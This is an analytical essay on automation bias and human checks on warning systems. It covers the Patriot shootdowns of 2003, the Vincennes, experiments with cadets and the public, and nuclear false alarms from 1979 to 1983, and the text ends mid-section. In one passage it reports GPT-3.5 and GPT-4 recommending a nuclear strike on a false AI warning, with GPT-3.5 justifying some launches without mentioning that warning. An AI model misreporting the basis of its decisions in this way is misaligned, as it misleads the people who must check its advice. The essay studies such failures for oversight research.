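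### Hawley's two causes

Hawley's team blamed the shootdowns on "undisciplined automation" and "automation misuse". Hawley's article *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) defines undisciplined automation as automating functions without due regard for effects on human performance. Designers automate whatever they can and leave operators to watch for errors. Automation misuse, or automation bias, is unwarranted reliance on the resulting system.

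Hawley's 2007 review traces the shootdowns back to the designers, who did little to establish which tasks the automation left for operators or whether people could perform them. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but the developers did not fully correct the problem, and the Army did not cover it in training. Crews practised what the Army's board of inquiry called "rote drills", and the Army often put inexperienced people in important positions. When the computer made a mistake in combat, the operators trusted it, as they had learned to do.

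Vane described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People find it hard to stay alert when nothing unusual happens for long periods, and an operator who has stopped following events needs time to understand them again. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco call the arrangement a "Catch-22" in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (2006). The Army automated the task because it thought the machine would do it better than a person, then expected people to recognise when the machine was wrong.

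Hawley concludes from this that an inadequately trained crew makes an automated system "de facto fully automated". He says the military often considered the official requirement for "positive human control" met if there was "a warm body" at the controls. His conclusion follows from the counterfactual test of effective control, because if a crew would authorise every shot the computer proposed, replacing the crew with a wire would not change the outcome.

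However, a crew needs more than training. Armed Forces Journal also lists adequate situational awareness, which the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado lacked. A highly trained crew with the same screen, no information about the wider airspace and no transponder signal from the aircraft might also have fired. Or it might have held fire, knowing that Iraq was unlikely to have such a missile or that tracks often change class after a few seconds. The benefit of better training is therefore uncertain.

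For the same reason, the Tornado shootdown is a doubtful example of automation bias. A commission error requires contrary evidence, and the Patriot crew had very little. They may have followed the machine because it was their best source. The F/A-18 shootdown is a better example if the Army's board was right that there was enough evidence to abort the interceptor, but Hawley doubted that judgment.

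Hawley had warned about these problems 11 years earlier, which adds to his credibility but also gives him a stake in being proved right. He knew the system well, interviewed people involved and had access to classified reports. But his study explained two failures in retrospect, with no comparison group of crews who had rejected a false track. He acknowledges that his field is good at predicting the kinds of error people will make, but poor at predicting when or how often they will make them.

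### Weighing the explanations

The Defense Science Board cautioned that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes. The main explanations apply differently to the two shootdowns.

| Explanation | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Classification software | Broad criteria matched a descending aircraft | Radar interference produced a false missile track |
| Identification equipment | Transponder failed; battery lacked Mode 1 codes | No clear role in Hawley's account |
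| Communications | Battery had only an indirect link to its battalion | Battalion's order had an effect its author did not intend |
| Doctrine and training | Crew learned to fire early and trust the system | Units relied on standby while leaving the automatic mode on |

#### Identification equipment

American officials said the failure of the British Tornado's transponder had caused the Patriot system to misidentify the jet, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a Pentagon news story. The British inquiry agreed that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement, but it listed eight contributory factors, five of them on the Patriot side.

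The transponder's failure was probably necessary for the Tornado's loss, but not sufficient. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 performed "very poorly" throughout the war, as it had in many exercises, so many aircraft must have failed to answer an interrogation without a Patriot shooting them down. The loss also required the Tornado to fly a path that matched the computer's broad criteria, towards a crew that would fire quickly.

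#### Software

Critics and the manufacturer disagreed about the software. In *Blue On Blue*, an investigation for a Texas television station, Riggs (2004) asked whether chronic technical problems in the upgraded system had contributed to the F/A-18's loss. A spokesman for Raytheon, which builds Patriot, told SpaceNews that the Defense Science Board had confirmed the system performed as designed.

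Raytheon's statement could be true of the Tornado and the software still be at fault, because the computer applied its criteria correctly but the criteria were too broad for a war in which nearly everything in the air was friendly. The false track on 2 April is harder to describe as the system working as designed. In both cases, better software could have prevented the loss even if the crew had acted the same way.

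#### Communications

The Defense Science Board found that Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and warships did not reliably share their tracks, so a battery could be "very much alone". Better links would probably have helped in the Tornado case, where the crew needed outside information. They would have helped less in the F/A-18 case, because the tactical director was already connected to the batteries but needed to know which mode they were in.

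#### Doctrine and training

Doctrine and training contributed to both losses, so they are the best candidate for a common cause. They also explain why the crews did not compensate for the other faults. The Defense Science Board thought that largely automatic operation, with crews trained to trust the software, would suit heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for Iraq.

Faults in the software and equipment produced the false warnings that the Patriot crews accepted. The accidents are better explained by this sequence of failures than by any one of them. A working transponder would have saved the Tornado, and a few seconds' delay probably would have too. Hawley argues persuasively that the crews were a weak last defence, but the people who made that defence necessary share the responsibility.

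### What the Army changed

The first changes came during the war. After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, stopped them from firing on their own authority, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that a battery facing a ballistic missile often has too little time to obtain permission. The restriction made another mistaken shot less likely but, in his words, "took Patriot out of the fight". Patriot units fired no more missiles in the war, and there were no more ballistic missiles to intercept.

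The Army later replaced the improvised practice of putting launchers on standby with a feature called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. If Weapon Safe had been in place on 2 April, the order to ready the launchers would not have fired a missile by itself. It would have protected the Tornado less, because the Patriot crew in that case chose to fire.

The Army also added oversight to the chain of command and used cases like the shootdowns in training. It accepted that the system could be wrong and taught operators to question its classifications. In 2006 it tested a new Fire Coordination Center at battalion level, reasoning that two people in a van could no longer handle engagements alone. The center was meant to give decision-makers a fuller picture without taking too long.

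Hawley reported that mistaken engagements and the conditions that caused them were still "all-too-frequent" in that test. Training for the test had fallen behind, so the results cannot show how well the new arrangements would have worked with competent crews. In 2017 he wrote that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script. The Army had not substantially lengthened training, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became proficient.

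After the British inquiry, the RAF's reviewing commander recommended two simpler remedies: an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of transponder failure. Both would reduce the number of false warnings reaching a Patriot crew, which is easier than teaching the crew to recognise them.

### USS Vincennes

People can also create a false warning from correct data. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus, and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship and identified it as an Iranian F-14 fighter. The captain relied on their reports when he gave the order to fire.

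The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and Navy investigators concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack led the crew to misinterpret the data. The displays also contributed, because operators had to compare successive altitude readings to tell whether an aircraft was climbing.

Trusting machines less might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have saved Flight 655. The captain of the Vincennes needed to see what the machine had recorded, or to have someone check the crew's reports against it. Human reports are therefore not always a safeguard against automation. Hawley points out that although specialists discussed the Vincennes widely, the Army's human-factors documents on Patriot never mentioned it.

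### How far the comparison with nuclear launch goes

Patriot crews and national leaders both depend on sensors and software to detect an attack they cannot see, and both may have to act before it arrives. But their situations differ in ways that affect how likely they are to accept a false warning.

| | Patriot in 2003 | Nuclear launch in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | Seconds to about a minute | Minutes at most |
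| Person who decides | Battery crew or battalion officer | President |
| People who review the warning | A few | Warning officers, commanders and advisers |
| Frequency of use | 11 engagements in one war | No launch on warning so far |
| Cost of waiting | Possible death of the crew or the troops they protect | Possible loss of land-based missiles; submarines survive |

#### Time

A president would usually have more time than a Patriot crew, perhaps ten or twenty times as much if the missiles came from another continent. The shootdowns therefore show human control under severe time pressure and are a poor guide to how a president would behave with 15 minutes. A missile from a nearby submarine could remove much of this difference. Extra time also helps only if new evidence can arrive before the decision. In the Tornado's case, a change in its flight path would have been such evidence.

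#### Seniority

The president has far more freedom to refuse than a Patriot battery crew, which follows rules of engagement written by others and may face punishment for departing from them. Nobody can order a president to launch. But the president would know much less about the equipment. Armed Forces Journal cites research suggesting that people need several years of full-time work to become competent at a job like a Patriot operator's, so a president would have to rely on officers with that experience.

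#### Reviewers

More people examine a nuclear warning than a Patriot alert, and some of them have data from a different kind of sensor. This is probably the strongest reason to expect a better result than in Iraq, where the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was almost isolated. But the F/A-18 shootdown shows that another level of command can introduce its own error. Extra reviewers need separate evidence, and they also need to understand what each order will do.

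#### Frequency

Iraq was firing real missiles, so a Patriot crew had good reason to take a missile warning seriously. A president in peacetime would have much less reason to do so. Air defence mistakes also recur, so crews and engineers can learn from them, whereas no country has a similar record of mistaken nuclear launches. In December 2024, for example, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea (Fabey, *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*). The Navy later published a summary of its investigation's findings (TWZ, *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*).

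Hawley's findings about boredom, trust and rote training probably apply better to warning officers, who sort tracks every day, than to the president.

#### The cost of waiting

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed that a missile was about to hit them. Holding fire could have killed them, while firing by mistake would destroy one aircraft. The risks for a president are almost the reverse, since a mistaken launch could kill millions of people, while waiting would leave submarines able to retaliate. A president who understood this would have much better grounds than the Patriot crew had for refusing to act on a doubtful warning.

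## Experiments with soldiers, the public and simulated nuclear warnings

Nobody knows how many false tracks Patriot crews rejected in 2003, so the shootdowns cannot show what share of the system's errors the crews caught. Experiments can measure that share because the researchers decide when the machine will be wrong. Several recent experiments have used military tasks, from identifying aircraft to deciding on a nuclear strike.

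Some of these studies also look for algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount a machine's advice even when the machine is more likely to be right. If officers mistook a satellite launch for an attack and the software identified it correctly, a leader who distrusted the software might order retaliation for an attack that never happened. A leader with automation bias would instead act on the machine's false alarms. Both tendencies weaken effective control because they make the decision depend on the source of a report rather than on whether an attack is happening.

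### Friend or foe

Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023; a version appeared in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024). Participants learned to recognise the aircraft by their wings and tails, practised on five images with feedback, then had 7 or 10 seconds to judge each of ten more. Every image was partly obscured.

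After giving a first answer, participants usually received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether its advice was right.

Participants changed 23 percent of the answers on which they received advice. Because the advice was random and each question had two possible answers, it would contradict the first answer only about half the time. If participants switched only when the adviser disagreed, they switched in about 46 percent of disagreements. They had some reason to switch, since they had averaged 53 percent correct during practice, barely better than guessing.

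Horowitz and Kahn mainly studied how reliance varied with a person's background in AI. They measured familiarity (hearing or reading about AI), knowledge (two quiz questions) and experience (programming and using AI applications). The table gives their estimates of how often people changed an answer after advice from the AI.

| Measure of AI background | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
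|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their own competence. In their view, people who know almost nothing about AI are slightly averse to it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot rely on it about as much as they should. A president who had used AI but didn't know how it worked might therefore be among those most likely to trust it too much.

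The estimates are weaker evidence for this account than they appear because they count every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. The least experienced people switched slightly more often than the most experienced, yet the paper interprets the first group's behaviour as aversion and the second's as good judgment. Better evidence comes from participants who had done badly during practice. Among them, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rather than introducing one rose with AI background from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions correctly, so the estimates for the most knowledgeable are based on very few people.

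### West Point cadets

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, a May 2026 preprint, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The comparison between cadets and the public used the easier images, which showed enough of the aircraft for participants to check the AI's advice. Across all trials with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice in 3.9 percent and the public in 9.0 percent. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI and attitudes toward it.

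Subtracting those figures from 100 would overstate the catch rates, because the researchers did not count people as following bad advice when the AI agreed with their wrong first answer, since they had nothing to change. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77 percent of the time and the public 52 percent. If each group was as accurate in the main task as in practice, the cadets caught about 89 percent of the wrong advice that contradicted a correct first answer, and the public about 65 percent. These are rough estimates, because the practice rounds had no time limit. Even so, the cadets seem to have done better than the pilots, students and clinicians in the earlier experiments.

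It is unclear whether military training explains the difference. The cadets knew more about AI than the public did. They also took the survey in 2025, three years after the public, and AI tools had become much more common in between. Kahn and colleagues argue that the time gap matters little for a shape-matching task, but acknowledge they cannot prove training was the cause.

Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 percent of the time, against 4.6 percent). The description made little difference to the matched public. The "tested" advice was no more accurate in this experiment, though it is sensible to give more weight to a well-tested system. Telling trained officers that warning software has passed its tests could therefore make them less likely to question it, even if the tests did not cover the situation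 they face.

The study is good evidence that cadets accepted bad advice less often than the public did, but it does not establish how often either group rejected a sound correction. The paper reports algorithm aversion in 44.4 percent of trials for cadets and 45.1 percent for the public, and concludes that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. That conclusion is doubtful because the cadets' figure represents 229 of 516 trials, and the AI would have been right in only about 258 of those trials. If the figure counted only rejections of good advice, cadets would have had to reject nearly nine in ten correct recommendations, although most of their first answers were probably correct already. The figure seems to include people who kept a correct answer when the AI agreed with it.

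The paper's historical example of algorithm aversion, the USS Vincennes, is also doubtful, because the crew appear to have misread the Aegis system's data rather than distrusted it.

### A simulated nuclear warning

*AI-nuclear integration*, a summary of an undergraduate thesis, reports two experiments by Tao that come closer to the decision a president would face. Tao modelled them on Stanislav Petrov's situation during the Soviet satellite alarm of 1983.

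In the experiment with people, 113 participants read about five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. Each crisis came with 25 warning indicators, such as a sudden near-silence in communications. Participants had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

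In the final crisis, the indicators suggested little danger. Two of the three groups also saw an assessment, supposedly from an AI system, that gave a 67 percent chance of attack and recommended a pre-emptive strike. Tao had written the assessment to contradict the indicators.

| Group | Share who launched in the final crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% |
| AI that had been reliable in the first four crises | 31.4% |
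| AI that had made one obvious mistake | 9.1% |

Among the 113 participants, these percentages correspond to 3 of 34, 11 of 35 and 4 of 44 people. The reliable AI raised the launch rate by about 23 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 41 points. The false warning probably persuaded some people, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

More than two-thirds of the people with the reliable AI still refused to launch. If about 9 percent would have launched without it, the AI led roughly a quarter of the rest to launch. This is evidence against the premise that people usually accept a wrong output, though tripling the chance of an unprovoked nuclear strike would be disastrous. The experiment may understate the danger for a president who receives a false report of missiles already in flight. Participants had to decide whether to start a nuclear war based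 on a 67 percent estimate, which gave them an unusually strong reason to refuse.

The launchers' reliance on the AI is hard to justify. The AI supposedly based its assessment on the same 25 indicators they could read, so it offered no separate evidence. They might have thought it interpreted the indicators better than they did, but four correct forecasts are weak evidence of that. A forecaster that was right only half the time would get four in a row right one time in 16.

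Tao suggests that training operators with simulated AI failures could protect them against automation bias. The group that had seen the AI make a mistake launched about as rarely as the group with no AI. But the AI was wrong in the final crisis, so people who had learned to ignore it would do as well as people who had learned to judge it. Seeing one failure might have replaced automation bias with algorithm aversion. To find out, researchers would also have to give this group a true warning.

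The experiment with language models gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the participants' role and ran each model ten times per condition. Without the AI assessment, neither model launched in the final crisis. With the reliable AI, GPT-3.5 launched nine times and GPT-4 four times. In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5 justified the decision by describing the indicators as high-risk, without mentioning the AI's warning. Both models are now old and the samples are tiny, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. But they illustrate how a second AI could repeat the first one's mistake while appearing to confirm its assessment.

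No journal appears to have published the thesis, and no one seems to have replicated the experiment. Tao acknowledges that most participants had no relevant expertise and that no group received the same assessment from a human. The result justifies a larger experiment but is not a reliable estimate of what nuclear officers would do.

### Uncertainty and human advice

The peer-reviewed study *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found greater reliance on AI in a different simulation. Participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to remember how one had been marked and decide whether to fire a missile at it. A robot gave them advice that, unknown to them, was random.

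In an experiment with 135 people, participants reversed their identification 58 percent of the time when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy in those cases fell from 72 to 54 percent. In another with 423 people, participants reversed theirs 67 percent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 65 to 41 percent.

These participants probably deferred to the advice more often than the cadets partly because the marks had disappeared and they could not check it. They rated their initial confidence at only about 55 out of 100, and the less confident they were, the more readily they changed their minds. A president with no separate evidence might be more like them than like the cadets, who could compare an aircraft with a guide. But these participants were university students and online volunteers, and Holbrook and colleagues did not consider the task particularly stressful.

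Part of what looks like automation bias may be a general willingness to take advice. At West Point, the cadets switched about as often after advice from a human analyst as after advice from an AI. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 other US military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in a command simulation. They then faced a wartime dilemma about how many soldiers' and civilians' lives to sacrifice. Of those advised by a robot, 49 percent changed their answers after the advice, compared with 48 percent of those advised by a human.

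The dilemma had no correct answer, so it measured the adviser's influence, not the cadets' ability to catch errors. Some cadets might also have changed their answers if the researchers had asked again. Still, the similar results for human and machine advisers suggest that replacing warning software with human analysts would not make a leader better at rejecting false warnings unless the analysts had evidence of their own.

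### What nobody has tested

No published experiment appears to have tested serving heads of state or the staffs who assess real nuclear warnings. Nor has one reproduced the stress of a crisis in which people believe millions may be about to die. Governments may have done so in classified exercises, but no results are public.

The effect of a shorter deadline is also uncertain. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people switched answers about three percentage points more often on the harder images, but they had both less time and a more obscured view on those images.

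*Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a workshop in which participants, including former military advisers, worked through a simulated nuclear crisis three times: without disruptive technologies, then with AI-generated misinformation and other disruptions, and finally with added warnings about bias. Participants tended to trust the AI when its output matched their own views and dismiss it when it did not. If nuclear staffs did the same, officers who already expected an attack might accept a false alarm and then reject a correct all-clear.

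The workshop report gives observations from discussion but no catch rates. Every group also repeated the same crisis in the same order, so practice could partly explain their behaviour in the later rounds.

### An exercise for nuclear staffs

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025), attendees at an expert discussion knew of no process or metrics for assessing proposals to expand the use of AI in nuclear command. The share of system errors that people catch in a realistic exercise would be a useful first metric.

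Warning officers and senior commanders could play themselves, with former senior officials playing the president. They would use a copy of the warning system that is not connected to the live network. Officers would first spend several weeks sorting ordinary tracks to develop normal habits with the software. This matters because, as *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) warns, years of apparently flawless service could lead leaders to trust a system despite little evidence that it would work in a real attack.

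The organisers would then introduce four kinds of case at unpredictable times:

| What is happening | What the software reports | What rejecting the report would mean |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | Attack | Catching a false alarm |
| Attack | Attack | Discarding a true warning |
| No attack, but one sensor suggests an attack | No attack | Discarding a sound correction |
| Attack, visible to one sensor | No attack | Catching a missed attack |

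Some teams would receive the assessment from software, others the same assessment from a human analyst, and a control group would see only the sensor data. Random assignment would let the organisers separate the effect of automation from the effect of advice in general. They could also compare a five-minute deadline with a 15-minute one, using the same evidence, and vary whether a second sensor provided separate evidence.

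The organisers should record which evidence each person opened as well as what they decided. This would separate officers who never looked at the contrary evidence from those who saw it and followed the machine anyway. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* calls the first behaviour weak automation bias and the second strong automation bias.

To pass, a team would have to do more than reject most false alarms. Suppose Team A rejects 90 percent of false alarms and 60 percent of true warnings, while Team B rejects 70 percent of false alarms and 5 percent of true warnings. Team A rejects more false alarms, but Team B is much better at telling them from true warnings, scoring about 2.2 on the *d′* scale of sensitivity compared with Team A's 1.0. The organisers would have to report both rejection rates, because a government that feared a mistaken launch far more than a missed warning might still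 prefer Team A.

If teams catch around half of false alarms, measuring that rate to within ten percentage points would take about 100 independent decisions on false alarms. No team could face many false alarms without learning to expect them, so the exercise would need dozens of teams or several years.

For safety, everyone would have to know that the exercise was not real, so it could not reproduce the fear of an actual attack. If the staff caught most of the false alarms, that would be only modest evidence that they would do well in a crisis. But if they often accepted false alarms even without that fear, it would be reckless to rely on them to stop one in a real crisis.

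## Whether a warning can be checked in time

The argument's third premise, No check, is that there is too little time to verify a warning independently. Duty officers have faced several false alarms of nuclear attack. They rejected the best-documented ones within minutes, mainly because they could see data that had not passed through the faulty equipment.

### The alarm of November 1979

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint command of the United States and Canada, judges whether missiles are heading for the continent. On 9 November 1979 its screens showed a mass attack by Soviet missiles. So did screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then controlled American bombers and land-based missiles. NORAD had been testing its computers with a simulated attack, and the simulated data had somehow entered the live warning display. After four months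 of investigation, NORAD's commander wrote to the Air Force's chief of staff that his own staff could not reproduce the failure and that he did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it (Hartinger, 1980).

Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, NORAD officers later told Senator Gary Hart that they had thought the warning was very probably false almost from the start. Air & Space Forces Magazine says the officers took three minutes to recognise and correct the error.

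At least one senior official seems to have believed a warning like this. Robert Gates, a former National Security Council official, retold a story from Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. Brzezinski's military assistant woke him at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski thought the president would have three to seven minutes to decide and was convinced the United States had to retaliate. A minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone Carter, the assistant called a third time to say other warning systems showed no launches.

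The story is second-hand and its date is disputed. The National Security Archive dates the calls to 9 November 1979, while Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates them to 3 June 1980. If the story is roughly right, Brzezinski accepted the false warning, and people further down the chain checked it just in time.

### The alarms of June 1980

The June alarms are better documented. Hart and Goldwater investigated them for the Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), and Defense Secretary Harold Brown described them to Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

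At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. The count soon jumped to 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, whose officers had no sign of a launch, but within two minutes SAC had ordered its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Six minutes after the first false report, SAC's screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles, supposedly detected by early-warning radars. Six minutes later, the Pentagon's display began to show 200 missiles, and then 220 land-based missiles, all of which had supposedly already landed.

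A faulty chip had caused the false alarm. NORAD tested its lines to the other command posts by continuously sending messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos.

Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, for three reasons. The sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not fit any pattern a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. Brown told Carter that the duty officers had suspected a false alarm from the beginning because the sensor data were missing.

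The officers needed less than 32 minutes to check the warning. The formal conference on the threat ended 32 minutes after the first false display, about as long as a land-based missile would take to arrive. But according to Hart and Goldwater, the Pentagon's duty officer called that conference largely to make sure everyone knew there was no threat.

NORAD then ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and on 6 June the chip failed again. SAC's display showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's showed six, and the one at the alternate command center in Maryland showed 2,020. SAC's crews started their engines a second time. After the first alarm, engineers had installed a program to recognise a repeat of the error, but it missed this one, and officers caught it instead. A conference began two minutes after the first false display, and NORAD immediately said it had no confidence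 in the data.

These alarms were unusually easy to check. The sensors were working correctly, and the error arose in the equipment that prepared NORAD's outgoing messages. Data from the satellites and from the main radars watching for submarine-launched missiles also went directly to each command post, so an officer could compare them with NORAD's messages on one display board. Data from the other sensors went only to NORAD. If NORAD's computers had processed those data incorrectly, officers elsewhere would have had nothing to check the result against.

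The fault was also easier to notice because the chip behaved randomly, which gave the officers two of their three reasons for doubt, the illogical numbers and the disagreement between command posts. By contrast, the simulated attack of 1979 looked real because NORAD had designed it to. After the June alarms, NORAD switched to a backup computer that gave all the command centers the same information. This would prevent confusion in a real attack, but officers could no longer detect an error by noticing that their screens disagreed.

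### How officers and engineers responded

Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences about possible threats to North America between January 1979 and June 1980. Four led to a threat assessment conference, the next stage, and none led to a missile attack conference, which would have included the president. Officers therefore checked doubtful data about twice a week and nearly always settled the matter among themselves. This is good evidence that trained staff can check warnings quickly, but none of these cases tested whether a president could.

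Officers who reject false warnings must still accept true ones. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" after the officers had decided that the data were false, and asked whether those officers could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. Brown told Carter he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause people to ignore a real one.

Some of the repairs made checking easier. NORAD installed a display of the messages its computers were sending to the other command posts, which its officers could not see before June 1980. It also changed the format of the test messages. SAC had instructed its duty officer to alert the bomber crews at any sign of an attack, but now told the officer to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data first under most conditions.

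NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but was refused for lack of funds. After the 1979 alarm, it got a separate test facility for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditing agency. The GAO considered the November and June failures preventable. However, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, GAO testimony given about four years after the alarms, said that false events were still occurring.

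The auditors also said the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis", while Hart and Goldwater said the United States had come nowhere near launching a nuclear war in June. Both judgments can be true, because the officers rejected the warnings long before anyone could have ordered a launch, but their precautions might have alarmed the Soviet Union. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, had complained to Carter about the 1979 alarm. In 1980 reporters asked whether Soviet officers who detected an American alert might raise their own, and an American defense official could not rule it out.

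### Petrov's alarm

In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched several land-based missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, suspected a malfunction. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Depp and Scharre, 2024) says he did so because there were suspiciously few missiles and the early-warning radars had not picked them up. It says Petrov reported a malfunction, while *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) says he chose not to alert his superiors. Both could be true if Keating means that Petrov did not report an attack.

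The value of the radar evidence depends on how long Petrov took to decide, which Depp and Scharre do not say. A radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon, several minutes after a satellite could detect its plume. If Petrov decided before then, the radars would have detected nothing even in a real attack, so he must have relied on his expectations.

He had good reason to expect a larger attack, because a few missiles would have left most Soviet weapons intact. Suppose one in 20 real attacks would begin with so few missiles, while half of all false alarms would show so few. The low number would then have cut the odds of a real attack to a tenth of what they were before he considered it. But an officer who reasons this way will also tend to dismiss a real attack that begins with a few missiles, such as one aimed only at the country's leaders.

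Petrov has become the standard example of a human who stops a machine's mistake. Besides the system's conclusion, he knew how many missiles it had reported, what a real attack would probably look like, and whether another kind of sensor had also detected a launch.

### Why the record looks so good

All the known false alarms ended without a launch, but this is partly a selection effect. If an officer had believed one and a president had retaliated, the resulting war could have destroyed many of the records and killed many of the people who might have studied them. Researchers would therefore tend to find a record of successful checks even if checking were fairly unreliable.

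The absence of a mistaken launch is still some evidence that false alarms can be caught in time, because a small mistaken strike would have left survivors to record it. But the alarms of November 1979, 3 June 1980, 6 June 1980 and September 1983 provide only four examples of a false alarm being rejected. Even if they were a fair sample of independent alarms, they would be compatible at the 95 percent confidence level with a failure rate of up to 53 percent. The two June alarms were not independent, since the same chip caused both and the officers had seen its effects only three days before the second.

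Other gaps in the record make alarms look more dangerous than they usually were, because people forget the ones that are easiest to dismiss. NORAD's spokesmen thought that equipment sent false data two or three times a year, but NORAD did not keep records of these errors before June 1980. On 28 May 1980, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the public did not learn of it for decades.

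The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have ended worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or if US-Soviet relations had been more tense. This is persuasive, because either would have made an attack seem more likely. But officers have also rejected some false warnings in tense conditions. The June 1980 alarms came when relations were already bad, six months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and false warnings also occurred during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

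### Two sensors and one model

Dual phenomenology, the American rule that two kinds of sensor must confirm an attack, works because different kinds of sensor have different causes of false alarms. In October 1960 a radar in Greenland registered echoes from the moon as a missile attack, but the moon would not have looked like a burning rocket motor to an infrared satellite. Events on the ground or in the atmosphere can produce heat that resembles a rocket's, but they do not give a radar a solid object to track.

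Suppose that each sensor gives a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 occasions. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong together on

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

of occasions. Now suppose that a tenth of each sensor's false alarms come from a cause that affects both, such as a cyberattack or a faulty software update. Those shared errors alone will produce a double false alarm on

1/10 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000

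of occasions. The remaining errors will coincide by chance less than once in a million occasions, so they hardly change the total. Although each sensor is exactly as reliable as before, double false alarms are now about 100 times as common. If each of the 6,500 potential missile events that American crews examine every month counted as an occasion, a double false alarm would occur about eight times a year instead of once in 13 years.

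Automation can create this kind of shared cause through a fusion model, which is software that combines data from several sensors into one assessment. If the model wrongly reports 1 time in 1,000 that satellite and radar agree, the leader will receive a false double confirmation about that often. The second sensor will then give almost no protection, even though it works perfectly. The chip failure of June 1980 had a similar effect when SAC's display showed false missile detections and attributed them to the radars. Officers recognised the mistake because they could also see the sensor data directly.

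A fusion model can also make the sensors' errors depend on each other less obviously. When a satellite reports a launch, the software may point the radar at that part of the sky and accept weaker returns. This is a sensible way to find a real missile early. But if the lower threshold means that the radar registers clutter as a missile after one in ten false satellite alarms, the joint false-alarm rate will again be 1 in 10,000, and the leader will see what looks like independent confirmation.

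Depp and Scharre ask whether the United States should require two AI systems, with different algorithms and training data, as well as two kinds of sensor. This "dual algorithm" approach could catch an error that only one model makes. It would help less if both models received the same corrupted sensor data or were trained on similar simulations of an attack. It would be better to give one model only the satellite data and the other only the radar data, then show officers both results before any software combined them.

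When two sensors must agree, a missed detection by either can prevent confirmation of a real attack. If each detects 99 percent of attacks and their misses are independent, both will detect the same attack about 98 percent of the time. An enemy might also blind one sensor. Even when the sensors agree, their agreement doesn't show why someone has launched a missile. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine-launched missiles in a training exercise, and one briefly appeared able to reach the United States. Two sensors could both have detected those missiles correctly without showing that the launch was an exercise.

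### The Chinese ship

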